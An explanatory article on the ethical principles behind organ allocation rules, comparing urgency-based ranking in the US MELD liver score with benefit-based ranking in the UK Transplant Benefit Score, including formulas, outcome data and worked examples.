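# Distributive principles in clinical triage and organ allocation algorithms

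## What an allocation rule does and which principles it can follow

An allocation rule is a published procedure for deciding who receives a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Organ transplantation relies on such rules every day. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any given time, most of them in need of a kidney, while surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Many hospitals also have rules, called crisis standards of care, for allocating ventilators and intensive care beds if an emergency exhausts their capacity. An allocation rule is often a formula that turns facts about each patient into a score, which sets the order in which patients receive offers. Whoever writes the formula has to choose or combine distributive principles, which are stated reasons for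 giving a scarce good to one person before another.

### Who writes and runs the rules

National rules for allocating organs date from the 1980s. Cyclosporine, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplant, had improved results so much that demand suddenly rose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025), no national system existed to meet that demand, and the public doubted that hospitals were sharing organs fairly. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). All transplant hospitals and organ procurement organizations, the regional nonprofits that recover organs from donors, must belong to the OPTN. The network makes allocation policy, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network.

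The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit in Virginia, operated the whole network under a single contract from 1986. HRSA has since split the work among several vendors and given the OPTN a board independent of any contractor. HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation’s Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* shows that UNOS still ran the matching system in December 2025, under a contract that UNOS (2026) expected to end by December 29, 2026. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the system's data and publishes waiting times and survival figures for each hospital. In the United Kingdom, one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant, manages the national waiting list and oversees the allocation policies.

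### The parts of a rule

Allocation begins when a hospital decides whether to put a patient on the waiting list, before any ranking. US hospitals set their own criteria for this, and a patient whom one hospital turns away may receive a transplant at another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of organs*, part of a 1999 regulation that transplant specialists call the Final Rule, sets minimum listing criteria as a goal, but the variation persists. This matters for fairness because a hospital can ration organs through its listing decisions without acknowledging it. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes doctors keeping old or very ill patients off lists that were supposedly first-come, first-served.

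Once a patient is on the list, and so becomes a candidate, the hospital reports the measurements the formula uses, such as blood type, height and laboratory results. OPTN policies (2024) forbid allocation based on race, sex, religion, financial status or political influence, among other things, and bar any race-based variable from estimates of kidney function.

When a donor organ becomes available, a computer produces a match run, the ranked list of candidates for that organ. It removes candidates whose size or blood type is incompatible with the organ, then ranks the rest by classes or by points. *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, a white paper from OPTN's ethics committee, explains that if candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital form one class, a candidate just outside that distance ranks below all of them, however ill that candidate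 becomes. In a points system, distance is one part of the total score, and enough urgency can outweigh it. The US liver score, MELD, ranks candidates by their risk of death without a transplant, while the US lung score adds weighted points for several goals.

When candidates still rank equally, the rule needs a tie-break. Saudi Arabia's national transplant centre, SCOT, sets out an unusually explicit one in its *Liver Allocation Policy* (2025), which puts children first among equally urgent patients and uses time waited to break any remaining ties. A tie-break adds its own distributive principles to the rule, in this case priority for children and priority by waiting time.

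Every formula also misjudges some patients, so most rules allow exceptions. A US hospital can ask a national review board to give a liver candidate a higher score than the formula gives. If the board does not decide within 21 days, the candidate receives the score the hospital requested. This default protects candidates from a slow board, but the patients they overtake move down the list.

The procurement organization offers the organ in the order set by the match run, and each hospital has a limited time to answer, generally an hour for the candidate at the top. The surgeon or physician responsible for the candidate makes the final decision. The government said in the preamble to the Final Rule in the Federal Register (1999) that it did not intend to interfere with the discretion of health professionals and patients. A match run therefore sets the order of offers but does not assign organs,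 and the difference is large in practice. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press about a study that found a roughly 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney, partly because some surgeons accept organs that others refuse.

### Predictions and value judgements

Scores of this kind combine a prediction, such as how long a patient will live without a transplant, with a value judgement about how much that fact should count. Statisticians can test the prediction. If a score gives a group of candidates a 20% risk of dying within three months, about a fifth of those who go without a transplant should die in that time. No outcome data could show that preventing a death this month matters more than giving somebody else ten extra years. Persad and colleagues argue that people who say "medical need" alone should settle allocation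 are mistaken, because "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation".

Suppose one liver is available and four patients, A, B, C and D, could use it. Suppose also that the forecasts are exact, C has waited longest and D is the youngest.

| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Years gained in all | Gained within five years | Gained within one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
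| A | a few weeks | 3 years | just under 3 | just under 3 | just under 1 |
| B | 2 years | 15 years | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 years | 12 years | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 years | 14 years | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A rule based on urgency gives the liver to A. One based on benefit, meaning survival with the treatment minus survival without it, gives it to B. A rule based on waiting time gives it to C, and one that prioritises the young gives it to D. Doctors who agree on every figure in the table could therefore still choose different patients if they follow different principles.

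The last two columns show how a choice that looks statistical can involve a value judgement. Every benefit score has a time horizon, the period over which it counts survival. Over whole lifetimes, B gains by far the most. Over five years A and B are almost level, and over four years A leads, gaining just under three years to B's two. Over one year only A gains anything, so a committee that adopted "benefit" with a one-year horizon would, for these patients, in effect have adopted urgency. There may be good reasons for a short horizon, since forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach, but choosing one still changes who gets the liver.

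### The Seattle committee

An allocation process still depends on values when nobody writes them down. In the 1960s Seattle had far fewer dialysis machines than patients with failing kidneys, and a committee with no published formula chose which patients to treat. According to Persad and colleagues, it considered prognosis and current health, but also social worth and dependants. Its choices favoured parents and churchgoers. After *Life* magazine described the committee to readers nationwide in 1962, its work became a standard example of how not to ration. Sanders and Dukeminier, in a 1968 law review article that Persad and colleagues quote, wrote that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Thoreau, who wrote about solitude and civil disobedience, had no wife or children and stayed away from church.

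The criteria were hidden and some of them were bad, which are separate problems. Publishing a preference for churchgoers would have fixed only the secrecy, though publication does at least let outsiders find bad criteria and object to them. Congress eventually dealt with the dialysis shortage in 1972, when it extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to younger patients with permanent kidney failure. Money can buy more dialysis machines but not more livers, and the 1984 Act prohibits the purchase of organs for transplantation.

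### The main principles

Persad and colleagues sort eight simple principles into four groups. A lottery and first-come, first-served treat people equally. Sickest first and youngest first favour the worst-off. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years maximise total benefit. The last two principles concern social usefulness. Instrumental value favours people who will help save others, such as workers making vaccine in a pandemic, and reciprocity rewards past sacrifice. Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something relevant, though it can still be part of a good rule. They call a principle flawed if it lets in something irrelevant, which in their view spoils any rule that contains it. They judge two of the eight to be flawed, sickest first (urgency) and first-come, first-served (waiting time), and organ allocation had relied heavily on both.

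The best reason for ranking by urgency is that A has only this chance, while B, C and D may still be alive when the next liver arrives. Persad and colleagues reply that this assumes a temporary shortage. If there are never enough livers, rescuing B later means depriving someone else, and a patient whose disease advances slowly may end up just as badly off as one who is acutely ill today. Current sickness then looks like an arbitrary basis for allocation. They add that transplants do less for the sickest recipients, and that some centres have misrepresented patients' health to move them up the list. These are strong reasons not to rank by urgency alone, but they are less convincing as reasons to exclude urgency altogether. A patient who can survive two years without a transplant will have more chances of an offer than one who can survive two weeks, even if accepting any of those offers deprives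 someone else.

Allocating by benefit avoids a problem with allocating by urgency, which can give organs to patients who gain little from them. B would gain 13 years from the liver and A fewer than three. The objection is that adding up years ignores who receives them, so a year counts the same for somebody who has already lived 70 years as for somebody who would otherwise die at 20. Benefit is also hard to estimate because it requires two forecasts for every patient, with and without the transplant, and only one of them can ever be checked against what happens.

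Counting lives instead of years avoids comparing one person's life with another's. It gives no guidance on who should get a single liver, because exactly one person receives it whoever is chosen. It matters when a patient needs several organs at once, since a heart, lungs and liver that go to one recipient could have saved three. Persad and colleagues also give a hard case against it, a choice between one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Counting lives favors the three, even though they would gain 30 years in total and the 20-year-old would gain 60.

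Waiting time is easy to record, and many people think a queue is fair, some because it seems to give everyone an equal opportunity. In practice, people who hear of the queue early and can join more than one have an advantage. Katherine Screws, a patient from Phoenix, received a rare intestine transplant after registering at more than one hospital, which is legal and sensible but impossible for people who cannot travel. A long wait may also mean that a patient's disease is progressing slowly, as with C, who could live another four years untreated.

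A lottery would give each of the four a 25% chance. It needs almost no information, is hard to corrupt, and reflects the idea that each person's wish to stay alive deserves the same respect. Its weakness is that someone who stands to gain four months would have the same chance as someone who stands to gain 40 years. Few people would run a whole system this way, but a lottery is harder to fault as a tie-break between nearly equal candidates, and is arguably better than time waited for that purpose.

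Priority to the young favors D because D has had the least life so far. Unlike a preference by race or sex, it need not treat anyone unequally over a lifetime, because everyone who is old was once young. Applied strictly, though, it puts a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. It also does not account for how long the patient will live after treatment.

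Reciprocity applies most clearly to people who once donated a kidney or part of a liver and now need an organ themselves. Their sacrifice was serious, and the hospital has a record of it. The US lung committee chose to give all past living donors the same fixed number of points, and other candidates none of them. Extending the principle further, for example to people who led healthy lives, would require intrusive inquiries into their conduct. Because reciprocity rewards past actions, it also may not improve anyone's future health.

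Compensation for disadvantage is not a separate principle among the eight. Some candidates are hard to match through no fault of their own because they are very short or very tall, have a blood type compatible with fewer donors, or carry antibodies that rule out most donors. Without extra points, they would wait longer than equally sick people. Those points disadvantage easier-to-match candidates who are sicker or would gain more from a transplant. Compensating for social disadvantage is more contentious. The OPTN's ethics committee wants the score to allow for correcting existing disparities, but OPTN policy forbids race or financial status from influencing allocation "positively or negatively", so a US rule cannot simply award points for poverty.

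### Combining principles

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough, and the public seems to agree. Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* discusses a study in which small groups debated a choice among four patients and appeared to support a mixture of need, maximising and egalitarian principles. Persad and colleagues recommend the complete lives system, which combines youngest first, prognosis, most lives saved and lottery, and adds instrumental value in public health emergencies. It gives the best chance to people between roughly 15 and 40. Adolescents come before infants because adolescents have already received years of education and care, and have plans that an early death would cut off.

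A serious criticism of the complete lives system is that it does not specify how much each principle counts. D is younger, for example, but B would gain four more years from the liver. Persad and colleagues refuse to rank the principles in strict order, and they describe their proposal as a framework and "not an algorithm". Two hospitals could therefore both adopt it and give the liver to different people. Persad and colleagues might reply that public discussion should settle the balance, and they do ask that allocation systems be open to discussion and revision. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a match run requires numerical weights. The lack of weights also makes their comparison with the US points systems somewhat unequal, because only the points systems had published weights that critics could attack.

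### What US law requires

The National Organ Transplant Act, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, requires a national list and a computer system that matches organs to people "in accordance with established medical criteria", with particular attention to patients whose immune systems make matching difficult. The OPTN must let the public comment on its criteria and must address the distinct health needs of children. It must also help to distribute organs nationwide and "equitably among transplant patients". Congress added the quoted words in 1990, according to the Code's amendment notes, but the statute does not define "equitably". If Persad and colleagues are right, the phrase "medical criteria" also covers choices that cannot be made on medical grounds.

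The Final Rule more specifically requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and promote patients' access to transplantation. Policies may not depend on where a candidate lives or is listed, except as far as those other aims require. The performance goals include ranking candidates "from most to least medically urgent", using objective and measurable criteria where possible. Waiting time has lower priority. If the OPTN uses it as a measure, it should reduce differences in waiting time between hospitals, but not where doing so would mean transplanting less urgent patients. A family may still direct an organ to a person it names.

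The regulation sets the order of priority by the principle that Persad and colleagues reject, and then qualifies it. Among the four patients, it points towards A. A transplant that gives three more years of life is hardly futile, but someone arguing for B could appeal to the best use of the organ. The regulation gives no rule for weighing these two considerations and leaves that to the OPTN, separately for each organ.

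## Ranking by urgency in the US liver score

In allocating livers, the OPTN gives urgency almost complete priority over best use of the organ. Since 2002 it has ranked adult candidates by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time also affect the order, but less. A small group of patients in immediate danger, such as those with sudden liver failure, ranks ahead of everyone with a MELD score.

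### Why MELD replaced waiting time and bedside judgement

The earlier rules relied on waiting time and doctors' assessments. At first the system judged severity by where patients were treated, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a 2024 review in *BMC Medical Ethics*. Patients in intensive care came first, then those on ordinary wards, then those at home, so a hospital could raise a patient's priority by admitting them to intensive care. In the 1990s UNOS adopted the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which combined blood tests with two signs that doctors grade by judgement: ascites (fluid build-up in the abdomen) and encephalopathy (confusion that occurs when a failing liver stops clearing toxins). The score sorted patients with chronic disease into only three broad statuses, so waiting time determined the order within each.

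The time a patient has waited for a liver is poor evidence of how much danger they are in. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, pointed out that more than half the patients on the liver list had usually been in the least urgent status, where waits could last years. It recommended that the system stop using waiting time for the two less urgent statuses, according to *IOM releases report on organ allocation*.

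MELD came out of a different problem. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic first built it to predict survival after TIPS, a procedure in which doctors place a shunt inside the liver to relieve pressure in its veins. It turned out to predict three-month survival in chronic liver disease more generally. The original formula, as *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* sets it out, used three blood tests:

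MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Laboratories testing the same blood should get nearly the same numbers, and an auditor can check them afterwards. Doctors may disagree about how severe a swollen abdomen is, and each has a reason to see their own patient as sicker. Laboratory values also fall on a continuous scale, so they can separate patients whom the old statuses grouped together.

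*Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that deaths on the US list and removals from it fell steadily after 2002. At one European hospital, waiting-list mortality fell from 18% in the year before MELD to 10% in the year after. Across Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, it fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007. These before-and-after comparisons don't separate the score's effect from general improvements in medical care, but coincidence is less likely because similar falls occurred in places that adopted the score at different times.

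### The current formula

The OPTN has revised the formula twice. In 2016 it added sodium, producing MELD-Na, and on July 13, 2023 it switched to MELD 3.0, which also uses albumin and the candidate's sex. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, the briefing paper for the OPTN's board, gives the formula for adults:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

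Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that the liver clears from the blood. INR measures how slowly blood clots, and it rises as the liver makes fewer clotting proteins. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail, as they often do in advanced liver disease. Sodium falls as the body retains water. A damaged liver also makes less of the protein albumin. For values entered as natural logarithms (ln), equal proportional increases add equal points. At normal sodium, for example, doubling bilirubin adds about 3.2 points whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20.

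The two subtracted terms are interactions. Low sodium adds less to the score when bilirubin is high, and low albumin adds less when creatinine is high. The lowest albumin value used in the formula adds 3.7 points at a creatinine of 1.0, but only about a third of a point at 2.5.

The formula replaces any value outside these limits with the nearest limit:

| Input | Lowest value used | Highest value used |
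|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.0 | no limit |
| INR | 1.0 | no limit |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 125 | 137 |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Final score | 6 | 40 |

Candidates who have had dialysis at least twice in the past week, or continuously for 24 hours, get the maximum creatinine value, since dialysis removes creatinine from the blood without repairing the kidneys. The committee capped the final score at 40, so candidates who would score higher are treated as equally urgent even though their risks differ.

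Suppose a man and a woman both have a bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8, a creatinine of 1.2, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.5.

| Term | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| Sodium | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Sodium and bilirubin together | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| INR | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Albumin | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | −0.33 | −0.33 |
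| Constant | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Female sex | 0 | 1.33 |
| Total | 23.65 | 24.98 |
| Score after rounding | 24 | 25 |

Under MELD-Na both would have scored 23. Now she ranks ahead of him if they are in the same class on the match run. After rounding, the extra 1.33 points raise most women's scores by one point and about a third of women's scores by two. For example, a man with an unrounded 23.40 scores 23, while a woman with the same blood results has 24.73 and scores 25. The Merck Manuals' *MELD Scores and Mortality* gives three-month death rates of 4.7% to 20% for scores of 20 to 29, and of 25% to 60% for a score of 40.

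### Why women receive extra points

OPTN policy forbids allocation by sex, so the 1.33 points given to women need a justification other than a preference for them. The justification is that muscle produces creatinine, so someone with little muscle can have a nearly normal creatinine reading while their kidneys are failing.

*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* used German records to compare men and women who received livers without having been on dialysis. The women's estimated kidney function was much worse than the men's, at 52 against 69 mL of blood filtered per minute, but their creatinine was lower, at 0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL, which suggests healthier kidneys. Correcting for sex raised the women's creatinine to 1.19. Since the formula treats anything under 1.0 as 1.0, a woman with a reading of 0.94 received no points for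 creatinine, whereas 1.19 would have given her about 1.7 points in the original MELD. US research that Cafarella cites put the loss at 1 to 2.4 points.

Women already received fewer transplants than men before MELD was introduced in 2002, and MELD widened the gap. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that the shortfall grew from 9% to 14%, and that women on the list had 30% higher odds of death. Creatinine was one of several causes. Women are also smaller on average, which makes it harder to find a liver that fits, and they less often have liver cancer, which qualifies patients for exception points.

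The score uses sex only as a stand-in for muscle mass, which the OPTN's liver committee rejected because hospitals have no objective, widely available way to measure it. The committee also rejected cystatin C, another marker of kidney function, because it was too rarely available, and the usual kidney equations because most of them included race. The remaining options were sex and height. The committee concluded from the data that sex was more closely related to the risk of death and height to the chance of getting a transplant, and it chose sex because MELD is supposed to predict death.

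Some commenters objected that muscular women would gain points they did not need while slight men would gain none. They were right, and any correction based on a group average has this defect. The *BMC Medical Ethics* review says the points lack "biological justification". This claim is harder to accept, since the review also describes how lower muscle mass reduces women's creatinine. The committee found no gap between the sexes among candidates aged 12 to 17, so it gave all of them the 1.33 points. For transgender adults, the hospital records a sex for the calculation in consultation with the candidate, and may choose female for someone taking feminising hormones.

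### What the study behind MELD 3.0 predicted

In *MELD 3.0*, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the score with new variables and recent data. They studied adults who joined the US list from January 2016 to December 2018, excluding those who had exception scores, had received an earlier transplant or needed an organ other than a liver or kidney. They fitted Cox models, which estimate how each factor changes the rate of death, to data from the first 90 days on the list, and checked the result on a separate group.

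Overall accuracy barely changed. The C-statistic, roughly the chance that the patient who dies sooner has the higher score, rose from 0.862 to 0.869, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Cafarella reports that of the 514 people in the validation group who died, 62 moved into a higher band of scores and 17 into a lower one. The net improvement was larger for women (33 of the 221 who died, or 14.9%) than for men (12 of 293, or 4.1%).

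Kim and colleagues also simulated three years of liver allocation ten times. They predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list with MELD 3.0 and 7,850 with MELD-Na, a difference of less than 1%, or about 20 deaths a year. A separate simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients for the committee suggested that total deaths might not change, but that men and women would receive transplants at equal rates. The evidence was therefore stronger for fairer access than for fewer deaths.

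Albumin drew the most public comment. Doctors can raise a patient's albumin with an infusion, which lowers the score, and the American Society of Transplantation feared that some doctors would withhold an infusion the patient needed. The committee kept albumin because it improved the predictions. It also noted that most patients who need infusions have high creatinine, which leaves albumin with little effect on their scores.

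The *BMC Medical Ethics* review describes OPOM, a 2018 machine-learning model that was more complicated than MELD but led to fewer deaths in simulations. According to the review, MELD 3.0 was approved instead because people could verify it and understand it easily.

### What has happened since 2023

Before the change, Heimbach, one of Kim's co-authors, said that MELD 3.0 "corrects this problem" (Healio, *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women*, 2022). The results are more mixed. Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025) compared the whole list in the years before and after the change. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a multi-centre study of newly listed adults without exceptions over the same two years. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) followed new candidates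 for 180 days each.

| Source | Measure | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasencia | Transplants per 100 person-years of waiting | 78.7, 112.0 | 92.4, 108.9 |
| Plasencia | Deaths and removals as too sick, per 100 person-years | 19.5, 20.6 | 16.9, 17.2 |
| UPMC | Transplant within 90 days | 46.0%, 50.6% | 51.7%, 53.8% |
| UPMC | Survival to 90 days | 91.5%, 92.1% | 93.6%, 93.2% |
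| Di Napoli and colleagues | Survival to 180 days | 92.9%, 92.3% | 93.9%, 92.8% |

Both sexes received more transplants partly because surgeons performed more overall, so it is more useful to compare women with men. In Plasencia's figures, women went from about 15% below men to 3% above, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

Deaths are harder to interpret. Di Napoli and colleagues call the new score a failure because women still survive less often than men. But in their data the gap narrowed from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, and their headline result, a 16% higher hazard of death for women, combines both periods. They also say that each group covers 443 days of new listings, but the dates they give cover about 324 and 417. This discrepancy matters less than it may seem, because they followed every patient for the same length of time.

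The death rates Plasencia reported rose slightly for both sexes, though not by a statistically significant amount. This may be partly because the rate divides deaths and removals by time spent waiting, and faster transplants shorten that time. Among women, deaths and removals fell from 712 to 667 even though more women were on the list. As a share of all women listed, they fell from 8.8% to 7.7%, while the share for men fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. The gap between the sexes therefore narrowed as a share of patients listed, even though the rate based on waiting time showed it widening in the same records.

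The improvement in women's access may not last. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, compared changes for women with changes for men among 60,159 candidates. Women's relative odds of a transplant rose by 36% when the new score came in, but the gain had shrunk to 18% after three months. The model estimated that by September 2024 women's relative odds were lower than before the change, though that estimate depends heavily on the trend the model fitted. Adjusting for height removed the difference in transplant rates between the sexes. This fits the committee's own finding that height affects access. Correcting how the score predicts death does not remove that obstacle, because a large liver still won't fit a small person.

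### Exceptions for liver cancer

MELD measures how badly the liver is working. A patient with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, may have a low score because the liver still works fairly well, while the tumour grows beyond the point where a transplant could cure it. In 2002 the OPTN therefore gave these patients fixed scores in place of their calculated ones. Patients with a single tumour under 2 cm received 24 points, and those with a larger tumour or a few small ones, within set limits, received 29. The score then rose every three months.

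The original exception scores were too generous to cancer patients, who got livers sooner than other candidates and were less likely to die or become too sick while they waited. The OPTN cut the scores to 20 and 24 in 2003, then ended the exception for the smallest tumours and set the starting score for the rest at 22. Automatic increases still moved cancer patients up the ranking. In 2015 the OPTN introduced the "delay and cap" policy, which made cancer patients wait six months at their calculated score and capped their exception score at 34. *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases for liver* (Brock, Washburn and Marvin, 2019) lists this policy among the notable changes of the period.

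Since 2019 the standard exception score has been three points below the median score at which nearby patients received transplants. The OPTN now calculates that median around each donor hospital and updates it periodically, as in *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026). If the median is 28, a cancer patient gets 25, which ties with the woman in the example above and ranks above the man. Her score estimates her risk of death within 90 days, while the cancer patient's depends on how much competition there is for livers in the area. The exception therefore uses the same scale but follows a different principle, fair access to transplants.

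Exceptions also take account of what happens after the transplant. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes an analysis in which patients whose requests were denied had more and larger tumours than those whose requests were approved. Their cancers were arguably more urgent, but advanced tumours are also more likely to return after a transplant, so limits on tumour size make sense only if survival afterwards matters.

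### Ignoring survival after the transplant

For everyone else, MELD does not account for how long the recipient will live after the transplant, and it has no cutoff for patients who are too ill to benefit. Hospitals have to decide who is too ill themselves, which brings back some of the individual judgement that MELD was meant to replace.

There are practical reasons to accept this. Most recipients do well, whatever their score. In *A donor-recipient ranking model to optimize long-term survival post liver transplant*, 92% survived the first year and 85% survived three, which limits how many more lives could be saved over that period by choosing recipients differently. Favouring urgent patients has not clearly wasted organs either. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research in which adding sodium to the score cut deaths on the list by 27% without affecting survival after transplant. Urgency and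 benefit also overlap over short periods, as they did for patient A in the four-patient example.

Forecasts of survival after a transplant can also be poor. The *BMC Medical Ethics* review reports that the former US lung score had a C-statistic of 0.85 for survival on the list but only 0.58 for survival afterwards, not much better than guessing. A rule that relied on forecasts this weak would turn people away for little reason, but this argument weakens as forecasts improve. The reassuring figures for liver recipients also cover only three years, while the largest differences between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old come later.

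Age is the hardest case for ranking by urgency alone. Di Napoli and colleagues want the score to include it because older candidates die sooner than their scores suggest. Among candidates with scores above 34, 65% of those aged 65 or over survived 180 days, against 87.5% of those aged 18 to 35. If MELD exists to predict death, that is as good a reason for age points as the creatinine error was for the 1.33 points added for women. Yet age points would put a 70-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old with the same blood results, even though the younger patient probably has decades more to gain. Kim and colleagues considered age but left it out of the final formula. Anyone who approves of that must think something besides urgency matters, whether it is the years a transplant adds or the years a patient has already had.

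## Ranking by expected benefit in the UK liver score

Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has ranked most adults who need a liver by how much longer they can expect to live if they receive one. NHS Blood and Transplant does this through the National Liver Offering Scheme, using the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Unlike MELD, the TBS takes account of survival after the transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the scheme as the first they know of that offers organs according to a statistical prediction of benefit.

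Before 2018 a liver usually went to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital, and the centre chose one of its own patients, generally the one in greatest need. Centres measured need with UKELD, a score based on blood tests and much like MELD. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day of registration. A year later the group recommended ranking by benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, survival from registration remains the UK's test of any national scheme. Because this measure includes people who die waiting, a scheme cannot do well on it just by choosing the healthiest recipients.

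### Which livers and patients the score covers

TBS applies to livers from donors after brain death. Livers from donors after circulatory death, whose hearts have stopped, carry about twice the risk of graft failure. The local centre gets the first offer of these and picks the recipient itself. For an adult donor after brain death, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets the following order of offers:

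1. Super-urgent patients, such as those with sudden liver failure, by time since registration.
2. Patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, along with some other priority children and adults whose chronic disease has suddenly worsened.
3. Patients who need an intestine as well as a liver, then those who also need a heart or lung.
4. Children and small adults who could use the left part of the liver, if surgeons can split it.
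5. Other adults and larger children who need a liver, or a liver and a kidney.

TBS matters only at the fifth step, which the computer begins with a random draw. With 90% probability it selects the main list, which contains patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, then ranks the rest by TBS within blood-group rules. With 10% probability it selects the list for variant syndromes, which are conditions such as intractable itching that can justify a transplant even when the usual measures of liver failure look mild. For this list, it excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 10 kg and ranks the rest by waiting time.

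A benefit score would leave most people with variant syndromes near the bottom, because they are in less danger of dying soon. The draw gives them a share of livers that roughly matches their share of new registrations. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the computer allocated 491 of 4,910 livers, or a tenth, to this list. The scheme uses a lottery to choose between the two groups, then a queue to rank people with variant syndromes and expected benefit to rank the others.

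The top-ranked patient's centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer. If surgeons object to the organ for seven patients in a row, NHS Blood and Transplant offers it to every centre at once, and the centre that gets it chooses the recipient. In the ninety-month figures, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers that they had accepted for a patient named by TBS, little more than a third of the 6,623 liver transplants of all kinds. Other routes accounted for the rest. A high rank doesn't guarantee a transplant, since one patient received 34 offers.

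### How the calculation works

The score subtracts one forecast from another:

TBS = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Each forecast comes from a survival curve, S(t), which gives the patient's chance of being alive t days from now. The area under the curve is the expected number of days alive. With T standing for five years, or 1,826 days:

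TBS = ∫₀ᵀ S_transplant(t) dt − ∫₀ᵀ S_list(t) dt

Someone certain to live five years counts as 1,826 days. Someone with an even chance of dying at once or living past five years counts as 913. Statisticians estimated the curves from the UK Transplant Registry. Each model starts from a baseline curve and raises or lowers it according to these 16 patient factors and six donor factors:

| Group | Factors |
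|---|---|
| Patient's blood tests | Creatinine, bilirubin, INR, sodium, albumin |
| Patient's condition and history | Age, type of liver disease, kidney support, whether in hospital, ascites, previous abdominal surgery, year of registration |
| Patients with liver cancer only | Hepatitis C, level of the tumour marker AFP, size of largest tumour, number of tumours |
| Donor | Age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood-group compatibility, whether the liver meets the criteria for splitting |

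The forecast uses the donor's details, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next, and two patients can swap places in the ranking. TBS includes creatinine but not the patient's sex, so it has no counterpart to the extra points for women in MELD 3.0.

### What the five-year horizon does

The five-year limit hurts D the most of the four invented patients from the background section. It cuts D's gain from nine years, second only to B's, to zero. Under the limit, A gains about 2.9 years, almost as much as B, who gains 3.

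B, C and D would all live at least five years after a transplant, so the score counts exactly five years for each. Subtracting their survival without a transplant (two, four and five years) leaves three, one and zero, which ranks them by urgency, as any capped benefit score does for patients who would outlive the cap after a transplant. Survival after the transplant affects the score only for patients like A, who would die within five years of the operation.

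A longer horizon would change the gaps between them. Over ten years, B gains eight years, C six and D five, while A still gains 2.9. D overtakes C only when the horizon passes 13 years.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the designers' explanation that they chose five years because they had data for that length of follow-up but not for longer. This is a real constraint, and a forecast of somebody's survival in year 20 would be rough. But the five-year horizon gives all later years a value of zero, which for a 25-year-old is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough estimate would be.

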